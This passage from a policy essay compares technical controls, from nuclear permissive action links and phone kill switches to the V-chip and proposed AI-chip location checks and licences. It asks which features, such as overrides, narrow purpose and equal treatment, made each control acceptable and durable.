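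Wiesner was also modest about what the locks could do. He expected them to stop a psychotic individual and to deter troops from using a weapon without orders during a crisis. He did not claim they would stop a foreign power from using a captured weapon, because preventing that would require further work on weapons that destroy themselves when tampered with.

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered locks for all the nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, including those held by American forces. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, he had stopped sending weapons to the allies until plans for the locks were under way. Anyone who wanted the deployments to resume therefore had a reason to accept the locks. Commanders later saw that the locks also let them spread weapons over many sites in a crisis, making them harder for an enemy to destroy, without giving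 up control over their use.

The committee that had first promoted the locks thought Kennedy had gone too far. Its chairman, Chet Holifield, wanted them only where allies or saboteurs might reach a weapon, and saw no need for them on American ships. Most naval weapons at sea had no PALs. Submarines are hard to contact and carry no foreign troops, so the Navy relied on procedures that required many crew members to act together.

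Installation took far longer than planned. Wiesner's memorandum estimated that a crash programme could finish by August 1964. In 1974, when two NATO members fought each other, the Secretary of Defense learned that many of the shorter-range weapons still had no PALs. The work took another two years to complete.

#### The story of the eight zeros

A permissive action link (PAL) prevents a warhead from detonating, while the panel that launch crews used to enable Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States prevented a missile from launching. *The secret code is 00000000* (Bellovin, 2004) points out that the popular story of the American military defeating PALs by setting every code to 00000000 confuses them with "use control systems". The documents behind the story concern the Minuteman panel.

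The source of the story was Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who later campaigned for nuclear disarmament. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports that the military told Congress that nobody had ever used such a code to enable a Minuteman. Blair (2015) replied by reproducing part of a 1973 technical manual that gave 00000000 as the normal setting of the panel's switches. The launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A 1978 revision of the manual added a step for inserting an unlock code.

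Blair also quotes the Strategic Air Command's history of 1977, which describes removing the enabling code from the launch centres so that crews would have to receive it with a launch order. The documents strongly support his main point, that before 1977 the crews already had everything they needed to enable their missiles, but they don't show that anyone set a PAL in Europe to zeros.

The command installed a real code in 1977 because the code helped it save money. It wanted to employ fewer crews, which meant longer shifts, and to let one of the two officers on duty sleep during them. A sleeping officer could not watch the other, so the command needed a technical safeguard instead.

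### The phone kill switch

Smartphones became a common target for American street robbers in the early 2010s. In 2013 George Gascón, the district attorney of San Francisco, and Eric Schneiderman, New York's attorney general, began pressing manufacturers to make stolen phones useless, much as Lessig had imagined for car radios.

CTIA, the trade association of the American wireless industry, warned that hackers could disable phones, including those of police officers and soldiers. It preferred a shared database that would let networks refuse service to stolen phones. After carriers turned down a Samsung proposal to preload anti-theft software, Gascón said emails he had seen suggested they were worried about losing income from phone insurance.

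In April 2014 the leading manufacturers and carriers promised to offer a free anti-theft tool on new phones from July 2015. Minnesota and California then passed laws that also applied from July 2015. Minnesota let makers supply the tool as a download, but California required phones to have it when sold and to prompt owners to switch it on during set-up.

A typical lock works as follows:

1. During set-up, the owner links the phone to an account with a password.
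2. After a theft, the owner uses another device to mark the phone as lost, and the phone locks when it next connects.
3. If the thief wipes the phone, the manufacturer's server still has a record of the link and refuses to reactivate the phone without the password.
4. If the owner gets the phone back, the password restores it.

The California bill failed its first vote in the state Senate. It passed after its sponsor, Mark Leno, exempted tablets and delayed its start date by six months, which persuaded Apple and Microsoft to stop opposing it. The law let owners turn the lock off and required the lock to be reversible, which addressed the fear that a mistake would make a phone permanently unusable. EFF, the digital-rights group, still worried that the police might use the lock. Under the law, any government request to use it had to comply with an existing statute that generally requires a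 court order before officials cut off communications.

Officials credited the locks with a fall in theft. In the 12 months after Apple introduced its version in September 2013, iPhone thefts fell by 40% in San Francisco and 25% in New York, according to figures from the two cities. Consumer Reports estimated that the number of Americans who had a phone stolen dropped from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014.

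These figures can't show what the mandates achieved, because the falls came before July 2015. They are better evidence about the lock, particularly when compared with thefts of phones that lacked it. In the first five months of 2014, robberies involving Apple products in New York fell by 19% from a year earlier, while robberies involving Samsung products rose by more than 40%. Better policing would presumably have reduced both. But Samsung's phones were becoming more common, and some thieves may have switched from Apple products to Samsung's, so the comparison probably exaggerates the overall benefit.

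The laws may have contributed by making the lock standard on every brand and, in California, by prompting owners to use it. But phone theft in London rose again in the 2020s as gangs exported stolen phones to places where buyers wanted the parts or could still use the handsets.

### The V-chip

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required a V-chip in new television sets with screens of 13 inches or more. The Federal Communications Commission set a deadline of July 1999 for half of new models and January 2000 for the rest. Broadcasters send a programme's rating along with the picture, and the set compares it with a limit that a parent has chosen. If the programme exceeds the limit, the screen goes blank until someone enters the parent's code. If no parent has chosen a limit, the set shows everything.

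Broadcasters first threatened to challenge the law in court, since a government rating system would have raised free-speech questions, but then agreed to rate their own programmes. The law had given them a year to do so before a government advisory committee could recommend a system. Television makers only had to add a cheap component that used the same part of the signal as closed captions, and viewers without children could ignore it.

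Most parents ignored it too. In a 2001 survey by the Kaiser Family Foundation, an American health-research organisation, 40% of parents had a set with a V-chip. Of these, 53% did not know it, and only 36% of those who did know had used the chip to block anything. That comes to about 7% of all parents:

0.40 × 0.47 × 0.36 ≈ 0.07

By 2004 the foundation found that 15% of parents had used the V-chip. Some of the others presumably didn't want to, and for them it worked as intended, because it left the decision to parents. But it can't have reduced the violence that American children saw by much. It was easy to accept largely because it did nothing until a parent turned it on.

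### Limits on what the control does

Giving a control a narrow purpose addresses the fear that a government will use it for something else, and leaves fewer people with a reason to oppose it. O'Gara and colleagues describe a possible example, a cap on how many AI chips can exchange data at high speed. Small users would never reach the cap, but a developer would struggle to combine thousands of chips to train a very large model. However, an owner who bypassed the control on a few chips could use them to connect separate groups. Developers are also getting better at training models across groups of chips with only slow connections between them.

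Keeping data on the device addresses the privacy objection but gives investigators less information. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could enforce an agreed rule itself and report nothing to the regulator. Its owner would have more privacy but less freedom. When a reporting system makes a mistake, an official can ask the owner for an explanation before acting, but a chip that enforces the rule has already stopped the work.

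A graded response reduces the harm from such mistakes. The kill functions in algorithmic trading can cancel one client's orders without affecting other clients, and a chip with an expired licence could slow down instead of stopping. But a partial restriction also leaves offenders some use of the technology, and they can add chips to make up for the lost speed.

### Outside checks and shared keys

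Publishing a control's design helps answer the charge that it contains a backdoor. The Clipper chip used a secret cipher, so customers had to trust the government's claim that it was strong. O'Gara and colleagues propose publishing how a control works but not the rest of the chip's design, which could help competitors and attackers. A finished chip may differ from its published design, so proposals for guarantee processors include taking some apart to check that they match.

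An open design could also show that a chip lacks a particular feature. Petrie and colleagues would keep the system that destroys a chip after tampering separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A foreign government would find this separation more convincing if its own engineers could inspect the circuits.

Sharing the keys protects against one party acting alone. With the early PALs, neither custodian had the whole code, although someone who knew two of the four digits had only 100 possibilities left to try. Some later PALs disabled the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Sharing also causes delay and may let one keyholder block everyone else. Commanders who worried about losing contact with one headquarters would have worried even more about needing permission from two.

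### Overrides and appeals

Letting users override a control addresses the objection that a device cannot recognise an emergency or its own mistake. However, the people who would benefit most from the control may override it most often, as happened with drivers in the British trials of speed assistance.

For AI chips, how much computation an override allows matters more than how long it lasts. Suppose an override let a hospital keep its chips running for three days after its licence expired. The same override would let a developer with 10,000 chips, as in the earlier licensing example, complete only about a tenth of a 29-day training run, but a developer with 100,000 chips could finish it. An override that allowed each customer a fixed amount of computation would help the hospital without creating this loophole. It could also leave a record, so that the owner had to explain its use later.

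An appeal is slower, but it lets a person review the decision and consider circumstances that no designer foresaw. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a company would have to obey an order while it appealed, so winning might come too late to help its customers. O'Gara and colleagues also propose safeguards that apply before any order, including public consultation on the rules, advisory boards and protection for whistleblowers. They also propose reviewing the rules at least once a year.

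### Equal treatment and something in return

Applying a control to every competitor answers the complaint that it puts one at a disadvantage, but it can also impose the control where it has little use. Holifield complained that officials around Kennedy worried too much about treating NATO members differently. He thought the United States should judge each country separately, since some governments were more stable than others. The Chip Security Act faces the opposite complaint, because it covers exported chips and exempts those in the United States. That makes sense for an export control, but a foreign buyer may still take it as a sign of distrust.

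If a control also benefits the party it constrains, that party has a reason to want it. For convicted drivers, the benefit is being allowed to drive, and for foreign chip buyers, it could be permission to buy. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a developer could let a foreign state run an advanced model on secured chips without being able to copy or alter it. The state would get lasting, private use of a model that the developer might otherwise refuse to share.

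Whoever offers a benefit in return for accepting a control has to give something up. A government that promises easier exports has to allow some sales it might otherwise have refused. It also has to keep the promise, because a buyer who expects the government to go back on it has little reason to accept the control.

### Requirements for chip controls

O'Gara and colleagues drew up their requirements after an August 2024 workshop with specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy. The requirements reflect the judgment of researchers, most of whom would not be subject to the controls, but they are more specific than the general demand that a control be "reasonable".

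The first feature is privacy. A control should send out only narrowly specified data, with the owner's knowledge and, ideally, consent. O'Gara and colleagues would restrict monitoring to the most powerful hardware and perhaps to catastrophic risks, leaving lesser harms to ordinary penalties. They note that fear of leaks could make developers less careful about safety, since a company that expects its rivals to learn its secrets may rush to stay ahead.

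A control should also cause little disruption. Even rare faults add up in a large data centre. If a tamper sensor gave a false alarm once in 1,000 years on average, a site with 100,000 sensors would have about 100 false alarms a year. If each alarm destroyed a chip, the owner would have good reason to disconnect the sensors.

Some developers keep their most valuable systems on isolated networks to protect them from hackers. A control that needed a constant internet connection would force them to choose between compliance and security. Staff could load a usage licence onto an isolated network from a storage device, but a location check would have to rely on inspections.

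Finally, the control has to be economically viable over many years and across different makers' designs. O'Gara and colleagues expect it to add a small percentage to the cost of an advanced chip, though they give no figure. They favour methods that can work on existing chips, because every year of delay adds to the stock of chips without controls. Avoiding delay conflicts with the need for reliability, because testing takes time.

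### What opinion polls can show

General support for AI rules is high in the United States. In spring 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American policy group, asked 3,128 adults whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, or develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. Of these, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

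The question did not mention tracking or shutdown, so the answers are little evidence of opinion on either. Support for a principle often falls when people learn what the device will do to them. American drivers, for example, accepted a speed warning more readily than a pedal that resisted them. A useful poll on AI controls would vary the details in the same way, asking some people about a shutdown ordered by the company and others about one ordered by the government. For chip tracking, the opinions of foreign data-centre operators would matter more than those of the American public, who won't be buying the chips.

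### Eleven cases compared

The table compares controls that differ greatly in purpose. "Override" includes any lawful way for the constrained party to set the control aside.

| Control | Who is constrained | Who benefits | Override | Who operates it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock | Drivers | Mainly the wearer | Bypass button for faults | The device | Abolished in 1974 |
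| Alcohol interlock | Mostly convicted drivers | Other road users, and drivers who keep a licence | No | The device, usually under an official order | In use; effect fades after removal |
| EU speed assistance | Drivers | Road users | Yes | The driver | In all new cars since 2024 |
| Clipper chip | Phone users | Police | Buyers could choose another device | Police, with keys from two agencies | Few sales; abandoned |
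| US wiretap law (CALEA) | Telephone companies | Police | No | Company staff, under a court order | In force and later extended |
| PALs | Commanders and allied forces | The US government, and allies wanting deployments | Headquarters could release the code | Higher command | Adopted slowly |
| Phone kill switch | Phone makers and thieves | Owners | Owner can turn it off | The owner | In force since 2015 |
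| V-chip | Television makers | Parents | Yes; off by default | The parent | Universal in new sets, little used |
| EU trading kill function | Trading firms | Markets and the firms themselves | Firm decides when to use it | The firm | In force since 2018 |
| EU marks in AI output | AI providers and users | Readers and platforms | No general override | The provider | In force since August 2026 |
| Chip location check | Exporters and foreign buyers | US government, perhaps honest buyers | Audits may replace it; official waiver | Chipmaker or verifier | In the defence bill, awaiting passage |

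In most of the controls that lasted, the user or a regulated company runs the control day to day. Parents set the V-chip, trading firms cancel their own orders, and telephone staff connect wiretaps. Officials can make the rules or demand action, but they cannot access the device directly. Most of these controls also offer the constrained party money, safety or access to something it would otherwise lose.

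Overrides are less consistently linked to acceptance. The wiretap law and the alcohol interlock have lasted without an override, while the seat-belt interlock failed despite its bypass button. Dividing the Clipper chip's keys between two agencies did not make it acceptable either, perhaps because both agencies belonged to the same government.

These patterns can't prove that any feature caused a control to succeed. Nine features that a control may either have or lack can combine in 512 ways, and 11 cases cover about 2% of them at most. The cases are also hand-picked, and famous failures are better documented, through hearings and lawsuits, than controls that caused no trouble. Success may have had other causes, such as a cheap component or an unusually visible problem. Some entries also depend on judgment, such as whether to count a bypass button as an override if it sometimes failed when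 a driver was stranded.

Better evidence comes from cases where only one feature changed. The comparison of starter locks and continuous buzzers in 1975 cars came close. Chipmakers could run a similar test by offering comparable customers different versions of a location check, such as one with an outside audit and one without.

### When consent weakens the control

A control that people accept may achieve more than a stricter one that they avoid. Suppose a strict chip control prevents 90% of violations among the buyers it covers, but half of all buyers switch to another supplier. If violations are spread evenly among buyers, it prevents 45% of the total. A milder control that prevents 60% of violations and keeps 90% of buyers does better:

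0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

The number of violations the milder control prevents depends on which buyers avoid it. If one buyer in ten avoids it, and these buyers are mostly smugglers who commit half of all violations, the control prevents only 30% of violations. Honest buyers' consent is worth having, but participation can be high even when the people the control was meant to stop are not participating.

The same problem affects flexible rules. The Chip Security Act probably won votes with wording that lets the Commerce Secretary either accept audits everywhere, as exporters would prefer, or require timed replies where diversion is more likely. That wording moves the argument between exporters and supporters of tracking to the Commerce Department, where fewer people will be watching.
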